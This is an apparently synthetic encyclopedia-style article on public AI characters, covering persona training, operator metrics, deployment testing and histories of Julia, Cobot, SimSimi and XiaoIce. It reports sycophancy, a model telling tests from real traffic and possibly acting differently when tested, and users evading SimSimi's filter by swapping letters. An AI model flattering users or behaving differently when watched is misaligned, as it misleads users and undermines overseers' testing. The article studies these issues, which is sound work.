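# AI characters in public use: how large populations test them, how they fail, and how operators learn community norms

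## What a deployed character is and how the public tests it

A deployed character is a conversational AI system with a name or a recognisable personality that members of the public can talk to. Some have their own app, and others answer alongside human users in chat rooms or on messaging services. The best known are general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A character's operator is the company, research group or individual that runs it and can change it. Operators usually test a character before releasing it, but no test closely reproduces what happens when thousands or millions of strangers talk to it for their own reasons. The public has used such characters since the text-based online worlds of the 1990s, and operators have learned much of what they know about how characters fail from this use.

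The definition depends on what the public meets and allows any underlying technology, so a scripted bot can qualify. Fred the Webmate, whom the online magazine *Word* put on its site in 1998, was a depressive who had lost his job at a media company. Visitors typed questions, and the program spotted keywords and picked from a stock of replies written by a person. The staff could in principle have read everything Fred could say before release. Nobody can do that with a language model, because it generates each reply afresh and the operator can only make some kinds of reply more likely than others.

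If a user asks ChatGPT to talk like a pirate for ten minutes, the pirate is not a deployed character. No one else meets it, and it is gone when the chat closes. (If the user saves the pirate and publishes it for others to talk to, it becomes one, and the user has become an operator of sorts.)

A plain assistant is harder to distinguish from a deployed character, and trying to do so may be a mistake. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a plain assistant is already a character. It compares the language model to an author and "the Assistant" to a character whose lines the model writes. Part of the evidence is odd behaviour, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 referring to "our ancestors" when asked why humans crave sugar, which is a natural slip for a character built largely from human ones. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the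 idea explains. Users also seem to treat plain assistants as somebody. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated review of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Where the review found marked attachment, users were overwhelmingly attached to the assistant itself and seldom to a persona they had built. So an operator who writes no personality still releases one, and a plain assistant differs from a character like Fred mostly in how deliberately somebody chose its traits.

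"Personality" also needs a definition, since no character gives everyone the same answer. A workable one, from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), is the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone can write stiffly at work and loosely to friends and still have a single persona, because the person and the situation together predict the behaviour.

### Where the personality comes from

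Bram is an invented character, a night-shift baker who answers questions about bread. The operator wants him to tease people without being cruel. That trait can be added at several points, which come in a fixed order.

Pretraining comes first. Developers train a large language model to predict how text continues, using a huge collection of books, web pages and code. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, the model has to represent what each of them wants, and a model that can do this for millions of texts has learned a large cast of personas. These include gruff bakers and sarcastic forum regulars who tease people as Bram does. An operator who trains a model from scratch could add more texts about people who tease kindly. Some evidence suggests this would work.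 Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* argues for starting this early because an assistant otherwise inherits a patchwork of values from many speakers.

The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of example dialogues. For Bram, these would be exchanges in which someone confesses to a flat loaf, and Bram ribs them and then explains proofing. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a full method. It starts with about ten first-person statements describing the character; those for a humorous assistant include a willingness to tease so long as it stays respectful. A teacher model answers a set of prompts with the statements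 provided, the student model answers the same prompts without them, and training pushes the student towards the teacher's answers and away from its own. The student then produces 12,000 transcripts in which it describes its own character or talks with a copy of itself, and trains on those as well. Maiya and colleagues used this method to train eleven personas into three small open models. The training mostly changed the models' manner. When asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, caring and poetic versions all declined, each in its own voice.

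Training examples can teach a character more than the operator intended. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would say the words in each example. If Bram's dialogues include a joke at the expense of someone baking for a funeral, the most likely author of that line is a callous person, and on their account the callousness should also appear in conversations unrelated to bread. The examples don't have to be about the character. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that an assistant fine-tuned on third-person stories about human characters can take on those characters' traits.

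Developers then usually train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies, typically using human judgements of which reply is better. In reinforcement learning, the character's model writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. (An operator can also skip this training and send the user the best-scoring of several drafts.) If the human judges keep preferring the answer with a joke in it, Bram will tease, though nobody has written down that he should. Most sizeable operators combine several scores. OpenAI's cover correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, among other things (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The weights matter as much as the scores. Suppose a joke adds one point to Bram's score for liking and takes off half a point for politeness. The joke survives if the two count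 equally, but if somebody triples the weight on politeness for an unrelated reason, the joke lowers his total score and the training discourages it.

The system prompt is the layer that most operators write. It gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message, such as "You are Bram. You tease people about their bread, never about themselves." Platforms where the public builds characters usually divide this prompt into fields on a form, and not every field reaches the model. According to the guide for Storychat, a small platform of this kind, the short biography is only for human readers, so writing "act kind" there doesn't affect how the character behaves. The model does receive the description, the opening message and the sample dialogues, along with facts from a "lorebook" that the software inserts only when a keyword comes up.

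A system prompt is quick to change. OpenAI once edited ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday night as a stopgap, while the full return to an earlier model took about a day. But a character defined only by a system prompt is easier to break than a fine-tuned one. Maiya and colleagues gave models 500 prompts with an added instruction to stop playing the character, worded eight different ways, then used a classifier to predict which of eleven personas had written each reply. The prompted characters often reverted to the generic helpful assistant, and the fine-tuned ones kept their persona better on average. All three models had fewer than ten billion parameters, so the gap may be a different size in large commercial models.

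The last part is memory, the notes or excerpts from past chats that the software puts in front of the model when a user returns. If Bram's notes say that a user laughed when he told her that her loaf could stop a door, he will probably tease her harder next week. A user who asked him to cut the jokes gets a milder Bram. Memory can contribute to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. OpenAI saw this in some cases but had no evidence that memory makes sycophancy worse in general.

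Even then the character is not fixed. Character.AI, a service on which users built characters for one another, told creators in its guide, *Character Book*, that four things influence a reply: the written attributes, training from conversations (such as star ratings), the persona the user has set up, and the conversation so far. A carefully built word-game character might follow along if the user changes the subject. A long conversation can also cause character drift, in which the character moves away from its intended personality even though the model and its instructions haven't changed. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) shows this with a simulated user in distress.

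### What an operator can see

Once Bram is out, the cheapest evidence is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Few people press them. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, put the share of rated interactions often below a few percent, and the people who do rate are the delighted and, far more often, the annoyed. A little algebra shows how much damage that does. Let q be the share of replies that users would call satisfactory, and let a displeased user be k times as likely to rate as a pleased one. The share of thumbs-up among the ratings is then

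q / (q + k(1 − q)).

With q at 0.83 and k at 9.5, this comes to 0.34. Morandi and Viswanathan report the same figures for one real system, which was 34% satisfactory by the raw ratings and 83% after correction. To correct the ratings, they sort conversations by topic, estimate satisfaction within each topic, and weight the topics by how often people raise them rather than how often people rate them. In simulations, the corrected estimates were within 4 to 13 percentage points of the truth, compared with 25 to 43 for the raw average. The method worked only when the operator roughly estimated how often pleased users click and how heavily the thumbs-down outnumber those clicks.

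The other fault of ratings is that they record what someone liked at the time, and reweighting doesn't correct this. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 rated conversations, looking for ones that could leave a user with false beliefs or let the assistant make a judgement or decision that should be the user's. The conversations they flagged drew a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval fell well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice and showed regret, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief and shown no sign of noticing. An operator can instead try to infer satisfaction from what users type next ("no, I meant rye"), but Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got mixed results when they trained on such remarks. Answers to short questions improved, but answers to long, complicated ones did not.

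An A/B test assigns users at random to two versions of a character and compares what they do. Because assignment is random, the operator can attribute a difference between the groups to the version, within the limits of statistical noise, which ratings alone never allow. But the test covers only what the operator thought to measure. OpenAI admits that its A/B tests of one 2025 update did not adequately measure sycophancy, while some staff who had talked to the model said it felt slightly off.

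Operators of entertainment characters tend to watch engagement metrics, which measure how much people use a character, for example by the length of a conversation or the number of turns in a session. They also watch retention, the share of new users who come back a given number of days after joining. Every user produces this data, and behaviour is harder to fake than a rating, but these metrics don't show why people use the character. A two-hundred-message conversation with Bram could be a happy evening of baking, or it could be someone who can't get the recipe to work. Some of the longest conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe, at 40 to more than 300 exchanges, came from people who were consulting Claude compulsively and said they could not make decisions alone.

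Complaints reveal problems that no one thought to measure, and they include an explanation. But users only complain about problems they notice. In Sharma and colleagues' data, most of the people who had acted on a false belief still held it, and people who still hold a false belief don't complain about it.

The remaining source is the chat logs. Staff can't read millions of chats, so operators have models sort them and then look at the totals. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* is based on 1.5 million conversations handled in roughly this way. Averages from such reviews can hide higher rates of failure on particular topics. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic review from 2026 that found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The sorting models also make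 mistakes. When Sharma and colleagues searched for users who treated Claude as a master, the results included many who had made Claude call *them* master. For privacy reasons, the researchers could see only one transcript at a time, so they usually could not tell what a user did next.

### What changes at release

The plainest difference between testing and public use is scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a trial of one million has about a 10% chance of showing it, but a service with a hundred million conversations a day will produce it ten times daily on average. Tests can miss rare users in the same way. Bram's public includes someone with a severe allergy who takes the jokes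 literally, and a test panel is unlikely to include such a person.

Conventional tests are also easy to tell apart from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and ordinary traffic. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. A model that detects these cues may behave differently when it is being tested.

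One way to predict how a new model will behave after release is to take real conversations with the old model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Where the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, against 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. It was worse at predicting the actual rates. Overall, it was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change, and its worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The method also can't account for differences in how the public uses the new character, which may attract different people or be treated differently by the same people.

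Jones and colleagues note that a prompt which seems not to work may still work occasionally if someone repeats it enough. If a hostile user's prompt makes Bram say something vile once in 500 attempts, a tester who tries it ten times will very probably write it off as harmless. But if a thousand people on a forum each try it once, the chance that at least one succeeds and can share a screenshot is about 86%. Coordinated provocation, an organised effort by users to make a character say something offensive or out of character, can therefore work through repetition alone.

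Long conversations are also hard to test because many datasets and methods cover only a single exchange. In most of the cases where Sharma and colleagues found Claude reinforcing a distorted belief, the distortion grew as the conversation went on, so a one-question test would have caught only the mild beginning.

Slow effects are the hardest to measure. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial, careful by the field's standards, that assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion every day or to play word games for 21 days. The trial, which included a follow-up four weeks later, found no overall effect on loneliness or social health, but this is reassuring only about three weeks of use. The earlier work described in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) includes a three-week study made up of seven five-minute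 chats and a twelve-week study with 28 people. After release, an operator has months of data but no control group. Sharma and colleagues found that worrying conversations became more common in the Claude chats that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but could not determine the cause. New models had come out at about that time, but users may also have become more willing to confide, or different people may have started rating chats.

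Most of these measurements describe individual users, but many characters talk in front of a group. A community norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about how members of a group should behave. Norms differ enough that no single personality suits everyone. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges this about the default personality of ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. Bram's teasing might go down well on a forum of amateur bakers who often insult each other's crusts, and badly in a support group for people with coeliac disease. The posted rules of either place probably don't mention teasing, so an operator can look instead for acceptance signals, behaviour that suggests a community tolerates or likes a message, such as upvotes, replies, or moderators leaving it in place. These signals take a long time to collect and are easy to misread, partly because what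 a community does can differ from what it approves of. A joke may stay up because people liked it or because no moderator saw it.

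## The 1990s to 2001: Characters living in text-based communities

Some of the first characters to spend years among the public were in MUDs, or multi-user dungeons. *Mudding*, by Pavel Curtis, describes a MUD as a text-only virtual place that many people share over a network and can extend themselves. It has rooms with written descriptions. People move between rooms by typing directions, and everyone in a room reads what the others there say and do. A program that logs in and types looks just like a person doing the same, so a MUD was an unusually easy place to release a character.

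Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University had been running a character called Julia in such worlds since January 1990. *What's An Agent, Anyway?* (Foner, 1993) describes her at length. The program ran on a workstation in Pittsburgh and connected the way any player would. Julia spent much of her time walking around and making a map. In Time Traveller, the MUD where Foner met her, she had been to 1,605 rooms and could give directions to them. She also carried messages for offline players (144 messages for 98 players when Foner asked) and remembered when she had last seen somebody. She repeated things she had overheard, handed out small sums of the game's money and joined games of Hearts.

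Her conversation was much cruder. The program looked for certain strings of characters in a message and then picked, more or less at random, from a few replies that Mauldin had written for that kind of message. One section of her code, shared with a simpler robot called Colin, lists 24 patterns just for recognising that someone is asking whether she is a machine. When nothing matched, she often brought up ice hockey. A large part of the code deflected sexual advances. Julia mostly kept quiet unless somebody addressed her, and she answered a whisper with a whisper. Foner notes that robots without such manners were soon discarded.

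Residents treated Julia in very different ways. One young man, whom Foner calls Barry, courted her for 13 days in July 1992. He kept asking how she could answer so fast and asked outright whether she was real, but he also proposed having a child with her. He later asked other players, and one told him it was all macros. Mauldin, who supplied the log, was not sure that Barry ever worked it out. Other residents tried to keep newcomers from being fooled. When Foner introduced a colleague to Julia, about half the players the colleague met over the next two or three hours warned her that Julia was a program.

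Lara, who was planning to become a primary school teacher, thought Julia was a human who would talk only about hockey. She wondered whether Julia had some kind of disability, tried to be patient, and then began avoiding her. Lara therefore had no reason to ask her for a map or leave a message, and Foner counts this as a case of seeming human making a character less useful. After Lara worked out that Julia was a program, she went back and questioned her with much more interest, though she said she wouldn't try to make a real friend of a program. But Linda Julien, a programmer who had known all along what Julia was, told Foner that she missed Julia when Mauldin took the program offline for some months.

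Foner thinks Julia's human manner helped on balance, because it encouraged people to find out what she could do by asking her questions instead of reading instructions. His evidence is a few transcripts, one long interview, and his own experience as a newcomer who relied on her maps. This shows that some people reacted in these ways, but not how many.

Mauldin made the repairs by hand. When a judge in a Turing-test competition asked Julia her age, she answered that she was one year and ten months old, so Mauldin added a "contest mode" in which she gave her age as 21 and a half. Players in the MUD could not make such changes, and could not teach her to talk less about hockey. She did remember some things about them. If a player killed her character, she would ignore that player for days, though a bribe of a hundred pennies usually ended this.

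### Cobot joins LambdaMOO

Cobot was an attempt to build a character that residents could teach. A team at AT&T Labs introduced him in September 1999 to LambdaMOO, a mansion-themed MUD that Curtis had founded at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre in 1990. LambdaMOO had nearly 5,000 active accounts. Residents had built its rooms and objects and invented most of its gestures, and many had known each other for years. Cobot spent most of his time in the Living Room, which usually held five to twenty people.

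Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) write in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* that LambdaMOO had official policies on researchers, but much of the work lay in learning its unofficial and largely unwritten rules. Charles Isbell spent several months there as an ordinary user called HFh, making friends and raising the idea of a robot, before the team introduced Cobot. Residents disliked the idea of being recorded for unfriendly purposes, and they disliked "spam", text that clutters the room. So Cobot counted what people did in front of him without repeating their words, whispered most of his answers, and let anyone opt out of his statistics.

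Those statistics made Cobot popular. At first he could answer only one or two questions about why he was there. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2000), an earlier paper with the same main title, reports that 3 of every 1,000 events in the room were then interactions aimed at him. After the team let residents ask him whom they talked to most and who behaved like them, the figure rose to more than 50, over twice that of the next most popular resident.

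A count like this is an early engagement metric, and like many such metrics it included interactions from people who were annoyed. The Living Room also contained the Cockatoo, a virtual bird that occasionally repeated overheard remarks. It too drew a steady stream of interactions, mostly from people using the command that gagged it. Residents began competing for a high place on Cobot's list of favourite playmates, which raised the count and probably the noise. Some complained about the spam. Others felt that he had changed how people behaved in the room, though the team could not tell how much of any change was due to him. The team added a command that stopped him speaking aloud for a while, and it let a group of regulars order him to ignore particular players.

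To give Cobot something to talk about, the team had him match the words in a resident's remark to sentences in a long document and say one of the matches. The first document was the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Residents began talking to Cobot much more, and one complained to Isbell that his robot was turning into a communist. Many of the replies made no sense, but the team had the impression that people overlooked those and remembered the apt ones.

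Cobot learned some manners by watching residents. One popular gesture was the "zap," a small shock of static electricity, which some residents used as a friendly greeting and others used to show extreme displeasure. When someone zapped Cobot, the program looked up how other people had responded to that person's zaps and did the same, so nobody had to define the gesture for it. If it had no record of this, it used the responses to similar residents. This was a small forerunner of the methods proposed in 2026 for inferring a community's norms from where its accepted replies cluster. But Cobot could only learn how to react this way, not when to speak unprompted, which is harder to get right in a crowded room.

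### How residents could train him

For that, the team used reinforcement learning, with the residents supplying the rewards. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues list nine actions he could take on his own initiative. One was to stay silent. Four started a topic: he could announce that he wanted to discuss sports or politics, or read out a sentence from the sports or political pages of the *Boston Globe*. Two were versions of the "roll call", a local word game in which somebody tired of a news story might announce a roll call of everyone else who was tired of it, and those who agreed would join in. Cobot based his roll calls on either a noun or a verb phrase from recent conversation. The last two actions were to comment on the mood of the room ("It sure is quiet") and to introduce two people he had never seen interact.

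Every few minutes, on average, the program chose one of the nine actions at random, using learned probabilities. Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, and the program applied the signal to the latest of these actions. It also accepted gestures that residents already used on each other and on Cobot, treating a hug as a weaker reward than the explicit command and a spank as a weaker punishment. Cobot still answered when spoken to, and a resident who rewarded a good answer was unknowingly rewarding the last unprompted action instead.

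The program learned a separate policy (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation) for each user. Isbell and colleagues chose this design for three reasons. First, people want different things, so who is in the room matters more than almost anything else. Second, Cobot had to learn quickly, because feedback was scarce (fewer than 700 signals a month) and residents would stop training Cobot if they saw no effect. A single policy would have taken far longer to learn, because it would have had to account for the presence or absence of each of some 250 people. Third, the team expected a few residents to give much more feedback than everyone else, and didn't want them to decide how Cobot behaved in front of other people. To choose an action, the program mixed the policies of the users present.

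Suppose that Cobot has only three actions, and that Ana likes roll calls while Ben likes quiet. In the simplest kind of mixture, each person present has equal weight:

p(action) = ½ p(action for Ana) + ½ p(action for Ben).

| | Roll call | Comment | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's policy | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ben's policy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Both in the room | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

If Ben leaves, roll calls go back up to 0.80. Suppose Ana has rewarded roll calls 90 times and Ben has punished them 10 times. A program that added up everyone's feedback would score roll calls at +80 and keep making them even when Ben was alone with Cobot. With separate policies, Ana's 90 rewards make the program's estimate of her preferences more certain but don't change what it does for Ben. Separate policies also limit the damage one malicious trainer can do, a problem later operators addressed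 by filtering hostile feedback.

Isbell and colleagues refer to a method by their co-author Christian Shelton for the details of how Cobot learned and combined policies. The method is more elaborate than a plain average. Shelton's *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* starts from the point that one person's rewards are not comparable with another's. Someone who gives rewards twice as large should not get twice the control, so each person present gets votes that add up to one.

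With a plain average, people can get closer to what they want by exaggerating. Suppose Ana wants only roll calls and Ben wants an even split between roll calls and silence. If both vote honestly, the average is 75% roll calls. Ben can bring it down to the 50% he wants by rewarding only silence, but when Ana leaves, Cobot goes completely silent, which Ben never wanted. Shelton's algorithm instead estimates each person's preferences and votes on their behalf, adjusting the votes until no one could do better with a different vote (a Nash equilibrium). When someone leaves, it recalculates the votes from the same preferences.

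Shelton tried this on small simulated problems. In one, an agent could travel round either of two loops, and two people each rewarded a different loop. An agent that maximised the sum of the rewards would keep to one loop and never please the other person. An agent that averaged the two ideal policies would go back and forth in the middle. The voting agent picked a loop at random, completed it, and then chose again. These problems were much simpler than the Living Room because they had only a handful of states and the people were perfectly consistent.

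### Five months of feedback

The team first tested the learning version in a private room with a few friendly residents, mostly to tune the algorithm and decide how often Cobot should speak. That version went public on 10 May 2000. By 10 October, Cobot had taken 63,123 unprompted actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, with about one action in twenty rewarded or punished.

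Average reward usually rises when reinforcement learning is working, but Cobot's fell. Isbell and colleagues give two explanations, one of which is boredom. LambdaMOO's residents valued novelty, and the team had seen many objects there delight people at first and later annoy them. A learner may therefore keep giving people what they liked months earlier, after they have grown tired of it. The team admits that it could not measure this effect.

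The other explanation is that people stop giving feedback once they are satisfied. The team describes this pattern, and an example with invented numbers shows how it lowers the average reward. In the first month, 20 of every 100 actions are roll calls, and a resident who loves them rewards half, so the average reward is 0.10 per action. By the fourth month, Cobot has learned her taste and 80 of every 100 actions are roll calls, but she rewards only five. The average has halved to 0.05, even though Cobot does what she likes four times as often. She also stops punishing the occasional mistake.

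Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, plot a second curve that helps to separate this from growing annoyance. It shows the total amount of feedback, whether positive or negative. The total would have stayed about the same if residents had simply switched from rewarding Cobot to punishing him. Instead it fell too, both for all users together and for Users M and S, two keen trainers whose preferences he had demonstrably learned. That supports the team's explanation, though users who lose interest also stop giving feedback. It also complicates the corrections for sparse ratings that Morandi and Viswanathan proposed much later, which depend on an estimate of how often pleased users click. If Isbell and colleagues are right, that rate drops as the character improves, so an old estimate would make a better character look worse.

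Since average reward was no use, the team compared three things for each keen trainer: which actions the person had rewarded, which policy the program had learned, and what Cobot did when that person was in the room. For User M, all three agreed almost perfectly. M wanted roll calls, and the learned policy chose them with probability 0.99. User S preferred comments on the mood of the room, and these got a probability of 0.38, where pure chance would give each action 0.11. The team also reports the entropy of the policies, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices:

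H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a).

H is about 2.2 when nine actions are equally likely and zero when a policy always takes the same action. M's policy scored 0.03 and S's scored 1.93, so S clearly preferred some actions to others, while M strongly preferred a single one.

Few users trained Cobot heavily. Of the 254 who gave feedback, 218 did so 20 times or fewer, and only 15 did so 50 times or more. The team called the dedicated users "parents". User M alone gave feedback 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total. If Cobot had learned a single policy from everyone's feedback, he might have favoured roll calls with everyone in the mansion. Instead, his behaviour shifted strongly towards roll calls when M came in and returned to a more even mix when M left.

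Separate policies kept the parents' feedback from determining how Cobot treated everyone, but they did not help it learn what the other residents wanted. For the vast majority of those who gave feedback, the learned policy stayed close to an even spread over the nine actions. Isbell and colleagues suggest that most people gave too little feedback to reveal a preference, and may not have had a consistent one. An even spread favors talking, because eight of the nine actions involve saying something. If a resident wanted Cobot to be quiet but never typed "punish", Cobot would still speak nearly eight times in nine.

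In a few cases the program also learned that a preference depended on the situation. It tracked things such as how busy the room was, whether a person's friends were there and whether somebody had just made a roll call. User O seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had been several already or when Cobot repeated himself. User C had strong views about what Cobot should do during a party of roll calls. User P followed Cobot to his home, a room where Cobot was usually alone, and trained him differently there. The team thought these patterns fitted what it knew of the people, but it calls that evidence anecdotal, and it came from only a few users.

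Isbell and colleagues also warn that nobody can repeat an experiment like this. LambdaMOO's residents lived all over the world and came and went as they pleased, so the team could not run the same five months again with a different algorithm. They do not report a comparison with a Cobot that chose among the nine actions at random, so it is unclear whether residents enjoyed the trained one more. The team planned to keep adding new actions so that people would not tire of Cobot. That may well have been the right remedy for boredom, but feedback from one season would then have been about a somewhat different character from the one residents met in the next.

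## 2012–2019: Characters on mass messaging services and users who provoke them

Cobot had 254 trainers in five months, and many of them had known each other for years. Once characters moved to phones and messaging apps, they had millions of users. Most of these users didn't know who else was talking to the characters, and some tried to make a character say something vile.

SimSimi shows what the public does when it can write a character's lines. The Korean studio ISMaker started it in 2002 as a round yellow mascot that makes small talk. Anyone can teach it by typing in a sentence and the reply it should give. According to The Next Web's *This obscure Korean bot has quietly turned into a swearing machine* (2016), the program looked through its stored replies and returned one at random, and did not learn from conversation by itself. *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform*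 (Song, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports that SimSimi has more recently chosen the best match from 141.6 million taught pairs.

This design leaves rare sentences vulnerable to abuse, because other users have taught the program few or no harmless replies to dilute the insults. Suppose "hello" has 10,000 stored replies and twenty pupils each add an insult. If the program picks at random, it answers "hello" with an insult about once in 500 tries. But if the pupils attach their insults to a classmate's full name, which nobody else has taught, every reply to that name is an insult.

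SimSimi became a craze in Thailand in early 2012, and users soon taught it to swear and to insult politicians. The Nation's *Libel warning over sharp-tongued chat robot* reported that the technology minister had threatened to prosecute people who posted libellous replies, even if the program had generated them. PRI (2012) reported on 3 February that the developer had agreed to take a list of Thai curse words and erase them. Erasing curse words could not have been enough, because people can insult politicians without swearing. According to Fierce Network's *Thai chatbot opens defamation debate*, the developer gave in to pressure and withdrew Thai, after which SimSimi answered every Thai sentence with "I have no response". In English, it went on insulting the prime minister of the day and her brother, a former prime minister. Many later accounts say that Thailand banned the app, which would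 have been a more formal step.

Similar incidents followed in Ireland and Brazil. In March 2017, after complaints about bullying in Ireland, SimSimi began telling everyone there "I do not talk in Ireland for a while", as The Journal's *Controversial 'bullying' app SimSimi goes offline in Ireland* reported. A critic quoted in IBTimes UK's *What is SimSimi?* pointed out that the victim gets the abuse from a robot and can hardly find out who wrote it. In April 2018 the developer suspended the app, which was popular with children, in Brazil over sexual language, bullying and death threats. It called the suspension inevitable and acknowledged a significant negative social impact.

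SimSimi had a filter, but users could often get around it by changing a few letters. Song and colleagues studied 6.25 million English exchanges from 2019 to 2021, in which the program refused to answer 319,059 messages, or 5.1%. They then checked the next three messages after each refusal for a near copy of the refused one, with fewer than three characters changed, such as a zero for an "o". They found 26,930 such attempts, and 73.55% of them got an ordinary answer, which suggests that the filter mainly stopped people who didn't try again. The count of attempts is a little high, since changing "suck" to "sock" would seem to qualify, and it doesn't show how many of the answers were offensive.

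*Temporal Dynamics of Harmful Speech in Chatbot–User Dialogues*, a 2025 comparison of SimSimi's logs with a large set of ChatGPT conversations, found harmful speech significantly more common on SimSimi. Users' different purposes probably explain part of the gap, since most ChatGPT users wanted help with a task.

### XiaoIce and turns per session

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China on 29 May 2014, and within 72 hours users had added it to 1.5 million chat groups. Its developers used SimSimi as a benchmark for the first version but kept far more control over what XiaoIce could say. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how they built it.

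To choose XiaoIce's personality, the team collected human conversations from millions of people and labelled each person as having a "desired" persona or not, depending on whether the conversations contained things like swearing and bullying. Most of the desired users were young women, so the team made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who is reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny. This is an early case of an operator basing a character on a population's behaviour, but the reasoning is weak. Zhou and colleagues do not give the share of young women among all the users, so the result may only reflect who was chatting. It also does not follow that people want to talk to someone who resembles the politest users.

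Suppose someone writes to XiaoIce, "I have a pain in my stomach." One module fills in anything the message leaves out, such as whom "him" refers to, and labels its topic, intent and mood. It also draws up a matching description of the reply that XiaoIce ought to give. A dialogue manager then picks either general conversation or one of 230 special skills, such as reporting the weather or comforting someone in a very low mood. For general conversation, the program gathers candidate replies from three places:

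- up to 400 from a database of past exchanges, both between people and between users and XiaoIce
- up to 20 that a neural network writes on the spot
- up to 400 sentences from public lectures and news articles

A ranking model scores the candidate replies for relevance, coherence and fit with the persona, and the program picks at random from those above a threshold. If none qualifies, it uses a line written by a person, often one that changes the subject.

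By 2018, 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own earlier conversations. Like SimSimi, it reused much of what it and the public had said to each other, but its team first removed inappropriate content and kept only replies that suited the persona.

People had labelled the ranking model's training examples from 0 to 2. For the stomach ache, "Exercise is good for your health" got 0, a question about drinking hot water got 1, and an invitation to talk to XiaoIce as a distraction got 2. A reply rated 2 was supposed to show empathy and also be likely to "drive the conversation". In this example, the second requirement seems to have counted for more than the user's stomach ache.

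That fits the team's main target, conversation-turns per session, or CPS. It is the average number of turns in a conversation:

CPS = total turns ÷ number of sessions.

A hypothetical XiaoIce user has five sessions of 2, 3, 5, 12 and 93 turns. Her average conversation turns per session (CPS) is 115 ÷ 5 = 23, although four of the five sessions had 12 turns or fewer. If the operator then adds a weather report and she asks for it on five mornings, using one turn each time, her number of sessions doubles to ten, but her CPS drops to 120 ÷ 10 = 12.

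Zhou and colleagues knew about this problem and the opposite one. A bland reply like "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen a conversation while making the user less likely to return. They therefore averaged CPS over long periods, typically one to six months, and watched the number of active users as well. The figures for each version were:

| Version | Launch | CPS | Active users |
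|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million |
| 2 | July 2014 | 7 | 5 million |
| 3 | August 2015 | 19 | 20 million |
| 4 | August 2016 | 23 | 150 million |
| 5 | August 2017 | 23 | 500 million |
| 6 | July 2018 | 23 | 660 million |

"Active" here means subscribed, so the last column does not show how many people talked to XiaoIce regularly. The rise in CPS is also hard to attribute to better conversation, because the platforms, countries and features changed between versions. The team's A/B tests are better evidence, and most found smaller effects. Software for choosing new topics raised CPS by 0.5 turns over a month, and adding the second and third sources of replies raised it by the same amount in two weeks. Commenting on users' pictures doubled CPS in conversations that contained images. The module for reading a user's mood produced no significant change in CPS. Zhou and colleagues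 credit that module with raising active users on the social network Weibo from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months, but they compare only before and after and report no control group.

The XiaoIce team also compares its average of 23 turns per session with 9 for conversations between humans. A higher number is not obviously better, since two friends can decide where to have dinner in nine turns. The longest text conversation on record, in China, ran for 29 hours and 33 minutes and 7,151 turns. If it counts as a single session, it adds as many turns to the total as 311 average sessions. Although the team measured success by conversation length, it worried about such users. It set a 30-minute timeout to force breaks, had XiaoIce suggest bed to people who started a long conversation at two in the morning, and warned that a personality too perfect for any human to have might be addictive.

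### Tay's sixteen hours

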